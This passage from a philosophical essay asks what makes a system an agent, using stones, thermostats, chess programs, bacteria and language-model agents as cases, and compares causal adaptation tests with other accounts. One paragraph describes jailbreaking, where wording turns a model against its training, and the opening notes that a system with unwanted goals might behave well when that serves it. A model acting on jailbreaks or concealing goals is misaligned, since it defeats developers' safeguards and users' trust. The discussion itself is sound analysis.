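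Later work tries to separate a system's goals from its abilities. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that first estimates an AI system's abilities in controlled tests and then measures how fully it uses them on a task. Xu and Rivera train classifiers to recognise goal-directedness from a model's internal activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes of internal representations, partly because a system with unwanted goals might behave well when that served those goals. MacDermott and colleagues also see promise in examining a system's internals, and in changing its circumstances to find out which of its apparent goals still predict its behaviour.

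### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that all such choices are unavoidable. They start from a definition based on work by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and others, in which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its behaviour to meet them. They argue that each of these four conditions depends on a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

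Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick illustrates the first condition. The stick counts as part of the person for some purposes and part of the surroundings for others. Similarly, a thermostat might include the heater or only the metal strip and switch. For the second condition, Abel and colleagues compare a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks down. Only the bird seems to be the source of its own movement, but in a formal causal model this can depend on which variables we include.

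The third choice is which goals count as meaningful. A broken thermostat that always gives the same output seems to have the goal of giving that output, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The fourth choice is what counts as adapting. A thermostat that always switches on below 20 °C adapts if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

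Abel and colleagues argue for this philosophically and leave a formal proof to future work. They argue persuasively that anyone who attributes agency has to make these choices, but they also call the choices arbitrary, which is a much stronger claim. Yet they themselves mention a principle for choosing a frame, which is that it should help us predict or explain.

Physicists also use the term "reference frame", but their usage supports the parity argument less than one might expect. Whether a stone is moving depends on the reference frame, but if it falls past a thermostat on a wall, all observers at everyday speeds agree that the two are moving relative to each other. The parity argument requires only that we judge the stone and the thermostat by the same standard. A frame that counts a system's effects on its surroundings and excludes goals about its own motion can be applied to both and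 may still distinguish them. Nobody has shown that every reasonable frame would draw the same distinction.

### Can observer-relative agency matter morally?

If a system's agency depends on who is describing it, it seems strange that blame or moral concern should depend on agency. Dennett's early statements raised this worry. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), a critique by the philosopher Stephen Stich, quotes one saying that we can settle pragmatically whether something is an intentional system, without asking whether it "really" has beliefs.

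The philosopher Robert Nozick illustrated the objection to Dennett with imaginary Martians so intelligent that they can predict everything we do from the physics of our particles, as an engineer predicts a thermostat. They don't need the intentional stance, so from their point of view we would apparently have no beliefs.

Dennett replies that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but whether it works is an objective fact. Suppose the Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone. They can predict every finger movement and vibration of the vocal cords. But the broker could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and the market would have responded in the same way. Martians who don't see that are missing a real pattern.

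Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes this more exact. Listing every dot in a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular stripes with a few mistakes, describing the stripes and listing the mistakes takes fewer bits. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody ever finds that description.

Dennett then applies this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule about their neighbours. With enough cells, the grid can contain a computer that plays chess. An observer who knows the rule could work out the computer's next move by calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who realises that the cells are playing chess can look for the best move instead, with some risk of error. None of the physics is hidden, so the pattern doesn't come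 from ignorance.

This gives Dennett a way to separate the chess program from the stone. Newton's law already describes the stone's fall in a single line, so adding a desire saves nothing. For the chess program, the intentional description saves an enormous amount of work. But the saving comes in degrees and depends on what the intentional description is compared with. The program's own code may be only a few pages long, and compared with that, the intentional description mainly saves calculation, which the definition by length of description doesn't measure.

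Even an objective pattern may be the wrong basis for moral concern. A chess program is easier to predict as a rational agent than a newborn baby is, yet only the baby warrants moral concern. If moral concern depends on having experiences, it doesn't depend on how well the intentional stance works, so observer-relative agency doesn't undermine it.

Blame is more vulnerable, because it often depends on what someone believed and intended. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both predict her behaviour well over the years and attribute their errors to noise. But Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones does not. Dennett holds that even if Brown is right, there may be no deeper fact that makes Brown's account of her beliefs the true one. The patterns they see in her behaviour can be equally real, and the observer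 then chooses between them. If Ella had instead decided to harm someone else, there might be no fact about what she had intended beforehand, and so no fact about how much blame she deserved for planning it.

Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test that would make such patterns less dependent on the observer. A system has a pattern to the extent that a short program could translate its physical states into that pattern. This would count against Putnam's rock, because matching the rock to an automaton takes a list that grows with every step. It would not necessarily decide between Brown and Jones, whose translations might be equally short. Dennett thinks such ties hardly ever arise for people, because they are connected to the world in so many ways that few interpretations fit them. A thermostat has so few connections that we can't say whether its states are about a room, a water tank or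 a train.

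## Can changing the consequences show which systems are agents?

A rock of the right size can block a pipe as well as a valve can. A record of the rock's behaviour doesn't show that the fit is an accident, so a measure based only on how well a goal explains the record may count the rock as an agent. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this example to criticise the comparison between agents and devices that Orseau and colleagues proposed. They add that the comparison is of little use when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, because describing the choice through a goal is no shorter than stating it directly.

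Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule that determines what a system does given what it observes. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because if someone fits a wider pipe, the rock stays the same size and the water flows past it. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. This definition is a more precise version of Dennett's idea that reasons move an agent. If a system acts because of the consequences, it should act differently when the consequences change.

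### A mouse on ice

In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can head left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it heads for only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. A mouse that heads right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70, and one that heads left gets it with probability 0.30.

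The causal graph has three ordinary variables: the direction the mouse picks, its final position, and whether it gets the cheese. Arrows run from direction to position and from position to cheese. Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable a "mechanism" variable, which sets how that ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for position is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism for cheese is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for direction is the mouse's policy.

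Causal models usually assume that mechanisms don't respond to one another. For example, air temperature depends on altitude in the same way in every country, however high its mountains are. But the way a mouse chooses its direction can respond to where the cheese tends to be and how slippery the ice is. If the cheese starts appearing on the left 90 per cent of the time, a mouse that has learned this heads left. If the ice gets so slippery that the mouse slides the opposite way from where it heads 75 per cent of the time, it does best to head away from the cheese. The change has to last long enough for the mouse to discover it. If an experimenter moves the cheese for a single trial, the mouse will head right as usual, so the trial can't show whether it would adapt.

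To find these responses, the procedure changes one mechanism, holds the others fixed and looks for a change in the policy. Two further checks separate what the mouse wants from what it merely uses:

1. Suppose the mouse gets the cheese equally often wherever it ends up. It then stops responding to the state of the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. The cheese has no further effects in the graph, so this check leaves the mouse's response to the cheese's location intact.
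2. Suppose the mouse's position no longer depends on the direction it picks. It then has no reason to respond to the cheese's location either.

If a response persists under the first check but disappears under the second, the procedure labels one of the two variables a utility, meaning something valued for its own sake, and the other a decision. Here the cheese is the utility and the direction is the decision.

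The second check matters for natural systems that seem to adapt. Suppose a river splits around an island. Each flood wears down both channels, and the next year more water takes the deeper one. If the left bed were softer, more water would eventually go left, as if the river were adjusting to the results of its own flow. But more water would also go left if someone deepened that channel with a digger. The river responds to the channel's depth whether or not its own flow caused it, so it fails the second check.

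Real animals can fail this test too. Skinner gave hungry pigeons food at regular intervals regardless of what the birds did, and some kept repeating a movement as though it had brought the food. The proof that the procedure works excludes such cases because it assumes that agents always choose the best policy and never switch without a reason. It also assumes that only decisions show the response the procedure looks for, and that experimenters can set every mechanism as they like and the agent can notice. Kenton and colleagues say that without these assumptions, the procedure may find decisions where there are none.

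### Stones, thermostats and chess programs

A falling stone fails the test. If someone digs out the floor or stretches a net across it, the stone falls the same way until it touches something. Gravity also fails, because the Earth would pull just as hard even if a trampoline threw the stone back up.

The test also gives a reason to reject the goal of keeping the action stationary, even though that goal fits the stone's path perfectly. Imagine an iron ball falling instead, above an electromagnet under the floor that pulls noticeably only over the last metre. If the ball aimed at a stationary action for a 0.64-second trip to the floor, it would have to cover the first metre differently when the magnet is on, to allow for the stronger pull later. But it covers the first metre in 0.45 seconds whether the magnet is on or off, and with the magnet on it lands sooner.

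A goal that values every outcome equally still fits any system, including the stone. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026), which extends the causal account to groups, therefore calls an agent non-trivial only if some change in the other mechanisms would change its behaviour. By this definition, the stone is at most a trivial agent.

Kenton and colleagues test the thermostat by imagining that its heater cools the room. At 18 °C the metal strip still closes the switch, and the room gets colder, which keeps the switch closed. With the same walls as in the earlier examples and 0 °C outside, a unit that removes 1,800 watts takes the room down to −18 °C. The thermostat's policy hasn't changed, so by this definition it is not an agent. It could still have been a controller in the strong sense before the rewiring, because that sense doesn't require it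 to work with a new heater.

*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) simulates an abstract version of this failure. A controller senses a random 0 or 1, stores it, then acts, and succeeds if the result matches the original digit. Sensing and acting each go wrong 10 per cent of the time, and storage 5 per cent. A controller that acts on the stored digit succeeded in 78.8 per cent of 100,000 trials, while one that does the opposite succeeded in 21.2 per cent. At each stage, exactly the same amount of information passes through both controllers.

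The task still requires information. If the digit is unpredictable and can affect the result only through the controller, a controller that succeeds 78.8 per cent of the time must pass at least about a quarter of a bit through every stage. But measuring information flow can't distinguish a thermostat that warms the room from one that freezes it.

A learning thermostat could pass the adaptation test. Suppose it records how much the temperature changes in each ten-minute period, and averages the last ten periods with the unit on and the last ten with it off. When the room is too cold, it picks the setting with the higher average. At first the room gains 0.1 °C per period with the unit on and loses 0.1 °C with it off. After the rewiring, it loses 0.3 °C per period with the unit on. Six periods of this bring the "on" average down to −0.14 °C, below the "off" average, so after an hour the thermostat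 stops running the unit in a cold room. If it picks the setting with the lower average when the room is too warm, it will also use the rewired unit to cool the room in summer.

However, the rule for comparing averages never changes. If the new unit took a day to affect the room, the thermostat would learn nothing useful from ten-minute comparisons, and it would fail. The result therefore depends on which changes we try and how long we wait. In *agency from a causal perspective*, a later post by some of the same researchers, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues accept that adaptation comes in degrees. They suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to what range of changes. They also use Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. For example, a species may evolve warmer fur over many generations, while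 a person who notices the cold puts on a coat.

The classic chess program is harder to classify. It responds to each of its opponent's moves, but only by applying the same policy to a new position. The test requires a change in what moves lead to, such as a new rule that a player who forces stalemate wins instead of drawing. If the programmer enters that rule, the program will look for stalemates in its next search. The impossibly large table of replies makes the same moves under the usual rules, but someone would have to recalculate its entries for the new rule. Predicting and ranking therefore allow a change to one rule to produce a new policy. Whether the program has adapted depends on whether entering the rule counts as giving it information or as rewriting it.

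*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) draws a related distinction between executing a policy and generating one while running. It treats this as a continuum that starts with fixed procedures, followed by policies with adjustable settings, then planners, and finally systems that can generate policies open-endedly. A bimetal strip with no dial would be at the bottom, a thermostat with a dial one step up, and the chess program among the planners.

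A program can also learn chess from experience and pick its moves with a neural network, without looking ahead. During training, it adjusts the network after each game to make successful moves more likely. If the rules change during training so that stalemating the opponent wins, the program will learn to seek stalemate. If the rules change after engineers have frozen the network, the program will go on avoiding stalemate when it is ahead. Freezing the network therefore makes a program that passed the test fail it, even though its moves under the ordinary rules stay the same.

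Such programs normally stop in this way. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes learners for games such as backgammon and Go as searching for a good policy and then stopping. It recommends treating learning as continual adaptation instead.

However, an agent's policy can change even when its network is frozen. A language model's network normally stays fixed while people use it, but an agent built on one can save notes and read them later. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tests such agents in unfamiliar games. In one game, an agent had to assign guests to rooms. Even with information about which guests to keep apart, it left no safe room for the last actor, so it changed its plan to hold some rooms in reserve. In another game, after one failed attempt to fuse gems, an agent wrongly ruled out ever combining gems of that tier and kept repeating the same plan.

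### Counting the designer

The thermostat and the frozen network, like the stone, do not count as agents. Kenton and colleagues accept this for the devices alone, but say that the answer changes if we include the process that created them. If the thermostat's designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have designed it differently. The thermostat together with its design process is therefore an agent, and so is the network together with its training. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that the goal-directedness of simple agents often comes largely from whatever created them.

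The same reasoning covers reflexes. A spinal reflex that pulls a hand away from heat doesn't change if pulling away becomes harmful, but evolution would probably have produced a different reflex if pulling away had always been harmful. By contrast, no process would have made stones fall upwards if falling down had worked out badly. So there is a principled difference between even a simple thermostat and a stone.

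But the difference lies outside the thermostat. People usually think of an agent as something that exists now, so it would be odd to count a thermostat and a design meeting held forty years ago as one agent. The neighbour's sagging gate still fails the test. The carpenter's tilted gate, like the thermostat, passes only if we include its maker, who would have hung it differently if tilting it had made it swing open.

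The enlarged test also counts too many things as agents. If a plumber chooses a rock because it fits the pipe, the rock and the plumber together count as an agent. So do a falling stone and the person who dropped it to measure the depth of a well by timing the fall, since that person would have used another method if falling stones made no sound on landing. In these cases the person does all the adapting. Someone who thinks the designer likewise does all the adapting for a thermostat can accept everything Kenton and colleagues show and still deny that the thermostat is an agent.

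The result also depends on which variables the graph includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the graph, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility, because a different temperature scale would have led the designer to draw a different blueprint. Leaving out only the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out only correctness makes the thermometer the utility.

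Kenton and colleagues find each of these answers reasonable in its context. MacDermott and colleagues likewise treat agency as relative to the chosen variables. For example, a man whose garden sprinkler has broken has no agency in a graph about watering the grass, but may have plenty in another graph. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that better diagrams can remove such ambiguities, and propose that any practical measure of goal-directedness should include simulations of social practices.

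Another objection is that someone must first separate policies from ordinary variables, and nothing in a brain or a chip marks which is which. Kenton and colleagues suggest looking at repeated rounds of the same situation. Suppose a program picks one of several slot machines in each round. The choice and the payout in a given round are ordinary variables, while the odds and the program's rule for choosing are mechanisms. The program's rule in the second round depends on what happened in the first, so the odds influence the policy through earlier results. This works well if a system learns only between rounds, but people can change their whole approach partway through a round after a single surprise.

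### Three classes of information processing

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan and colleagues agree that behaviour alone can mislead, since the best poker player may lose because of bad cards. They propose that a system can be an agent only if its own activity changes the way it processes information. Such systems make up the highest of their three classes.

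In Class I, the output R at time t is the input I multiplied by a gain α, plus some random error ε:

R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t)

The gain may vary, but not because of the input, and anyone who knows the gain can work back from the output to the input, apart from the error. Class II systems apply a fixed transformation T, which may involve a memory of past inputs:

R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t)

In Class III, the transformation itself changes after each output, according to some rule G:

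R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t, where T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)

Kagan and colleagues simulated one example of each class. They used a thermostat for Class I and a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on past voltage or current, for Class II. Their Class III example is a memristor that also tracks slow averages of its own activity and uses them to adjust its sensitivity, much as a sensory receptor does. To compare the three, they plotted output against input and measured how long the output lagged behind the input. They also estimated the strength of the response in successive four-second windows as the input sped up from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second.

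| Measurement | Thermostat | Memristor | Adaptive memristor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output plotted against input | Two fixed levels of gain | A loop that repeats | A loop that drifts |
| Strength of response | Constant | Settles to a constant | Rises as the input speeds up |
| Lag | None | Small and fixed | Grows steadily |

A loop is a sign of memory, because the same input goes with different outputs depending on what came before. A drifting loop suggests that the way the system responds is changing too.

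The thermostat's place in Class I is doubtful. In the simulation, a regular on-off signal switches it between two gains regardless of its input, so it isn't regulating anything. The paper also lists classical on/off thermostats under Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which likewise switch fully on or off, under Class II. Class II fits both better. If the heater is on, we know that the room is below 20 °C but not whether it is at 12 or 19, so we can't recover the input from the output. Many thermostats also have a small memory. They switch on at, say, 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C, so whether the heater is on at 20 °C depends on whether it was on before.

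The parachutist also belongs in Class II. Kagan and colleagues put a simple resistor-capacitor electrical filter in that class, and its voltage approaches the input voltage by the same equation that describes the parachutist's return to a steady speed. The river around the island reaches Class III, because this year's flow reshapes the channels that will divide next year's water. These cases don't refute the proposal, since it offers only a necessary condition. But a river meets that condition and a thermostat doesn't, so the condition can't by itself explain why people find agency more plausible in machines than in falling water.

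### What the tests reveal about a system's inside

Kagan and colleagues want to judge agency by mechanisms instead of outward performance, but all three of their measurements use only inputs and outputs. Those can't always distinguish a changing rule from a fixed rule with a slowly changing memory. The ordinary memristor's resistance changes, but Kagan and colleagues call its rule fixed because its equations stay the same. The adaptive memristor's equations also stay the same, so it falls into Class II if we count its adjustable sensitivity as part of its memory. Abel and colleagues hold that agency depends on an observer's frame. Kagan and colleagues object that agency could not then be an objective feature of a system, but their own classes depend on someone deciding which changing quantities belong to the rule.

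For the adaptation test, experimenters must make a similar decision about what counts as the policy. They also need much more control over the system's surroundings, because they have to change the consequences and give the system a fair chance to detect the change. But the test can reveal a good deal about how the system works internally without anyone opening it up.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) illustrates this with a doctor whose treatment policy adapts when the pattern of disease in the population changes. An experimenter who can alter that pattern but can't observe the diseases directly can work out how common they are, and whether one causes another, just by watching the policy adapt. In simulations of randomly generated problems of this kind, the method recovered the causal structure with high accuracy even when the decision-makers sometimes chose the worse option.

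MacDermott and colleagues take the result to show that adaptation requires a causal model. The result doesn't show what form the model takes, since a table listing the best policy for every possible change would adapt as well as a planner, but the system must contain the information in some form. The learning thermostat's two averages are a very small causal model of how the unit affects the room, and a bimetal strip contains nothing that corresponds to them.

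## Must a controller's goals be its own?

A thermostat that had learned how its heater affects the room would still aim for 20 °C only because someone had turned the dial to 20. On one view, it therefore can't be an agent, because its target belongs to the designer or the user. The same applies to the chess program, since a programmer chose checkmate as its goal. This view separates people from machines more clearly than it separates machines from stones, since neither a machine nor a stone would have goals of its own.

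### Where people get their goals

People don't choose their first goals. Natural selection gave us hunger and fear, and parents and teachers gave us much of the rest. If a goal that comes from outside disqualifies a thermostat as a controller, then our goals seem to disqualify us too.

Whether a goal is a controller's own doesn't depend on whether someone else chose it. If a falling book knocks a thermostat's dial to 20, nobody chose that temperature, yet the target still isn't the thermostat's own. Parents may deliberately raise a child to love music, and the adult's love of music is still their own. So even if the goals evolution gave us belong to no one else, because evolution has no purposes, that isn't enough to make them ours.

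In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung wants any account of agency to leave open whether agents come from evolution, design or something else. This is partly for a practical reason, since a definition that rules out artificial agents from the start can't be used to describe how AI systems differ from one another. Dung allows that research might still show that only some origins lead to agency.

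The ability to change one's goals is a better answer, but having a goal of one's own must mean more than this if it is to separate people from thermostats. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) note that people still set most of the final goals of AI agents. A passenger tells a driverless car where to go, for instance, and the car works out the steps. They don't think agency has to be limited in this way, because people and other natural agents also form and revise their final goals. But we usually revise one goal in light of others, which also came from somewhere. A thermostat that lowers its target when electricity is expensive does something similar on a very small scale.

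### Guidance by the agent

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that a movement is an action if the agent guides it as it occurs, whatever its history. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, sets out the underlying definition of purposive behaviour. Behaviour is purposive if it is open to adjustments that compensate for interference, and if whatever explains the interference doesn't also explain the adjustments. Some mechanism guides such behaviour, but the behaviour is an action only if that guidance is the agent's own. For example, the widening of a person's pupils when the light fades is purposive, but it isn't something the person does.

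The condition about explanation separates the thermostat from the parachutist. A draught explains why the room cools, while the metal strip and the wiring explain why the heater comes on. A gust disturbs the parachutist's fall by changing the drag, and drag also corrects it. A stone dropped from two metres makes no adjustments. The marble in the bowl is a harder case, because the finger that pushes it aside doesn't explain why it rolls back.

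Frankfurt thought that the contrast between acting and merely moving applies to spiders as well as people. A spider that walks across the floor is doing something, but if a boy ties strings to its legs and moves them in the same pattern, the spider isn't doing anything. Spiders don't deliberate, so deliberation can't explain the contrast. Frankfurt held that the contrast is the same in people, and so can't depend on deliberation there either. Someone who thinks human action is special will deny that it is the same.

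Frankfurt also imagined a car that coasts downhill under gravity alone. The driver is happy with its speed and direction and never touches the controls. The car is still under the driver's guidance, because the driver is ready and able to step in. Gravity can therefore supply all the force in an action without guiding it.

This account doesn't settle whether the thermostat is an agent. We can contrast a person with the reflex that widens their pupils, but the thermostat has only one mechanism, and the definition doesn't specify when a mechanism counts as an agent. It also leaves this question open for the chess program, a bacterium and an AI system that corrects its own mistakes. Wong argues in *Interrogating artificial agency* that this gap exists because philosophers have mostly asked which movements of healthy adults are actions, which assumes that the adults can act. For a machine, we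 first have to ask whether it can act at all.

The account doesn't support the complaint about the thermostat's designer either. Frankfurt said explicitly that guidance doesn't depend on what came before the movement, so it doesn't matter who turned the dial. Having a goal of one's own also isn't enough for control. Di Nucci discusses Donald Davidson's example of a climber who wants to be rid of a companion hanging on the rope. The thought unnerves the climber so much that their grip slips. The desire is the climber's own and it causes the companion's fall, but the climber didn't control the hand that let go.

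### Acting to stay in existence

In another tradition, a goal is a system's own if the system's existence depends on it. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, define an agent as a self-organising system that adaptively regulates its exchanges with its surroundings and helps to sustain itself by doing so. They set three conditions: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. Abel and colleagues later drew on these conditions.

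A system has individuality when it sets its own boundary with its surroundings. Gravity holds the planets together, but people decide by convention what belongs to the solar system. A robot's parts may move as one unit, but its identity depends partly on what its designers and users find useful. If every individual needed an observer to mark it out, that observer would need another, and so on. A living cell avoids this regress by making the membrane that encloses it. A stone also has a surface whether or not anyone looks at it, but the stone does nothing to maintain it.

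Interactional asymmetry means that the agent is a source of activity in its surroundings and doesn't just undergo what happens to it. The agent doesn't have to supply most of the energy. A gliding bird, for example, lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements of its wings. Barandiaran and colleagues want to count this as action, but Rosenblueth and colleagues do not.

Normativity means that the agent regulates its activity by a standard it can fail to meet. A bacterium's standard is survival, so it is doing badly if it keeps swimming away from food. A thermostat that lets the room freeze is doing badly only by the standard of whoever wanted the room warm.

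Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio develop a related account in their 2015 book on biological autonomy. In an organism, some parts direct processes that help rebuild other parts, which in turn help rebuild the first. For example, blood vessels carry blood to the heart muscle, and the heart keeps blood flowing to the tissue of the vessels. The organism is an agent if some of these parts also act on its surroundings in ways that help maintain the whole.

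On both accounts, a bacterium is an agent, but a stone, a thermostat and a chess program are not. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three conditions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They argue that a language model fails the individuality condition because its own activity doesn't produce or maintain it, and that it has no norms or goals of its own making.

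A goal might count as a controller's own if pursuing it helps keep the controller working. This explains people's hesitation over the thermostat better than the origin of its goal does, but it may pick out living things instead of controllers. Suppose a thermostat in a mountain hut has electronics that fail below −10 °C, so it keeps itself working by heating the hut. An identical thermostat in a town flat is never at risk of getting that cold. Both switch their heaters at the same temperatures and by the same mechanism, so it would be strange if only the one in the hut controlled anything.

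A defender can answer the hut example by replying that neither thermostat is an agent, because neither builds or repairs its own parts. Self-maintenance may explain why success and failure matter to an organism, but it doesn't explain what makes something a controller. A candle flame helps to sustain itself by melting the wax that feeds it, yet it doesn't steer anything. A worker honeybee directs its sting, even though stinging a mammal usually kills it.

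### Learning to control

*The Necessity of Learning for Agency* (Räz 2016) argues that an agent must have control and must acquire it by learning. Räz requires the system to own the mechanism that produces its behaviour, meaning that its own experience shaped that mechanism, but does not require it to fully own its goal.

The main example is a simple learning program that plays a guarding game. An attacker shows an arrow and then moves left or right, and the program has to block it by moving the same way. At first the program doesn't know what the arrows mean, so it moves at random. For each arrow, it keeps a weight for each move, starting at 1, and adds 1 to the weight of a move whenever that move succeeds. The probability of a move is its share of the total:

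P(move | arrow) = weight of that move / sum of the weights of both moves

After nine successful moves to the right in response to the right arrow, the weights are 10 and 1, and the program moves right about 91 per cent of the time. Räz compares it with two programs that can't learn. One has the correct moves built in and blocks every attack from the start. The other always moves at random and blocks half the attacks. Räz counts neither as an agent, because designers or chance determine everything they do. The learning program isn't acting in its first rounds either, but after training its moves are very rudimentary actions.

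If the attacker then reverses the meaning of the arrows, the built-in program fails every time. The learner can recover, but slowly if it never forgets, because with weights of 100 and 1 it makes the newly correct move only about once in a hundred tries. In simulations that Räz discusses, programs that gradually forget do slightly worse while the rules stay fixed, but recover faster after a reversal.

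Räz accepts that newborn babies are not yet agents. The designers still choose the learning program's structure, its learning rule and what counts as a success, so the program learns a way to reach someone else's goal. Following Dennett, Räz describes this as a gradual transfer of control from the designers to the program, where "control" means that the behaviour is up to the system. In the strong sense, however, the built-in program already controls where the guard stands, since it uses the arrow to put the guard in the attacker's path.

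Copying raises a harder problem. If engineers load the weights 10 and 1 into a new machine, it will play and go on learning exactly as the trained one does, though it has learned nothing itself. On a strict reading of Räz's condition, only the original has acquired control. The same question arises for language models, because developers train a model and then run many copies. If a copy inherits the original's history, the system that acts need not have done the learning itself. If it doesn't, two machines with the same abilities differ in agency only because of their past.

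In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, but systems trained by supervised learning are not. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that an agent must learn to produce different outputs in response to different inputs. Butlin points out that supervised learning meets this condition, as when a program learns to label photographs from labelled examples. But labelling one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results, can also teach it that an output is useful because of what it leads to. A chess program trained this way may learn to give up a piece now in order to win later.

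According to Dung, Butlin goes further in a later paper, arguing that some reinforcement learners act for reasons because they represent what each action would lead to and how good that would be. Dung replies that philosophers usually require more, perhaps including the ability to reflect on one's reasons and reject them.

Dung's own account has five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness: seeking or maintaining certain states in many situations, in a way that makes it useful to predict the system by its goals.
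- Autonomy: starting to act without a prompt and, at higher levels, relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge.
- Efficacy: affecting the world without someone else's help.
- Planning: making decisions that build on one another over time, with a learned grasp of which steps are useful.
- Intentionality: acting for reasons.

Agency requires only minimal goal-directedness. A robot that moves entirely at random starts its own movements and affects the world, but it isn't an agent. A pocket calculator isn't one either, because it doesn't seek or maintain any state. Chess engines and all living things qualify.

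These conditions sort the cases very differently. Räz's is only a necessary condition, so passing it doesn't make something an agent.

| Account | Stone | Bimetal thermostat | Classic chess program | Bacterium | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barandiaran and colleagues | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent | Agent | Not an agent |
| Räz | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails, unless its brief chemical memory counts as learning | Passes, if copies inherit their training |
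| Butlin | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent, for the same reason | Agent, if reinforcement learning trained it |
| Dung | Not an agent | Borderline | Minimal agent | Minimal agent | Agent on several dimensions |

The results for the bacterium and the language-model agent are nearly swapped between the first account and the next two, because Barandiaran and colleagues ask whether anything is at stake for the system, while Räz and Butlin ask what it has learned. The stone fails every condition, but so does the bimetal thermostat in three of the four rows, so most of these accounts don't draw the line that the parity argument requires.

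### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model, lets it use tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and passes the results back to it. Dung held that a language model without such additions lacks even minimal autonomy and efficacy, since it waits for a prompt and produces only text. With tools, the model can change files or send messages, and a schedule can start it without a new prompt.

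*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) separates the freedom to choose means from the freedom to choose ends. Building on the adaptation test, it requires for agency only that a system generate actions towards some objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. Someone else may supply the objective. The thermostat fails because it can't adapt, not because of where its target came from. The paper places language models low on the scale of agency, partly because a model mainly represents correlations between prompts and responses.

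*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) sets a stricter threshold. It requires that an agent's accessible history, its changing repertoire of actions and its surroundings always influence its actions and goals, and that those actions and goals influence all three in return. By this standard, the language models of the time were not yet agents. Systems that keep notes and change their plans come closer, but they still fall short if a person fixes the final goal, because their history, repertoire and surroundings cannot influence it.

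Perrier and Bennett (2025) raise a different doubt in *Position*: whether language-model agents can keep to a coherent goal, as people who deploy them tend to assume. Perrier and Bennett argue that these agents inherit the faults of the models inside them, even with added memory and tools. One such fault is jailbreaking, in which a cleverly worded request gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. A thermostat doesn't have this fault, because wording can't change its target temperature. If a change of wording can turn a system away from its goal, the system may not have a stable goal at all, whether its own or someone else's.

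### On someone else's behalf

The September 2026 paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* sets five minimum requirements for agenthood: standing intentions, perception of the situation, appraisal of what matters in it, selection among permitted behaviours, and revision in response to feedback. The thermostat lacks appraisal. The paper's example of appraisal is a personal assistant that notices a critical warning at work, a burst of messages about a school event and a sign that its user hasn't moved for hours. The work warning would normally come first, but the messages would take priority if they reported that a child was on the way to hospital.

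The paper treats authority over a system as a separate matter. It defines a mandate as revocable authorisation from a person to act on their behalf. It counts a thermostat's set point as a very small mandate, because the person who sets it gives the device a task and can change or cancel it. The thermostat is therefore a "delegated system", while a program that writes code for a developer is a delegated agent. A program that plays a game against itself can be an autonomous agent, even if its makers gave it its goal, as long as nobody keeps authority over how it pursues that goal. A car described as autonomous is delegated if its owner chooses the destination and can override the trip.

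This fits upbringing quite well, since parents may have planned an adult's love of music but no longer have authority over it. It also means that two identical programs can differ in form because only one program's owner kept the right to revoke its task. The paper accepts this because the mandate concerns who has authority over a system, not how much of an agent it is.

The complaint about the thermostat's set point therefore confuses two claims, that the thermostat isn't a controller and that it controls on someone else's behalf. An airline chooses where a plane will go, but the pilot still controls the plane. Wong similarly argues that even if machines have only a borrowed agency, which they exercise for people, they can still act, and we still have to explain how.

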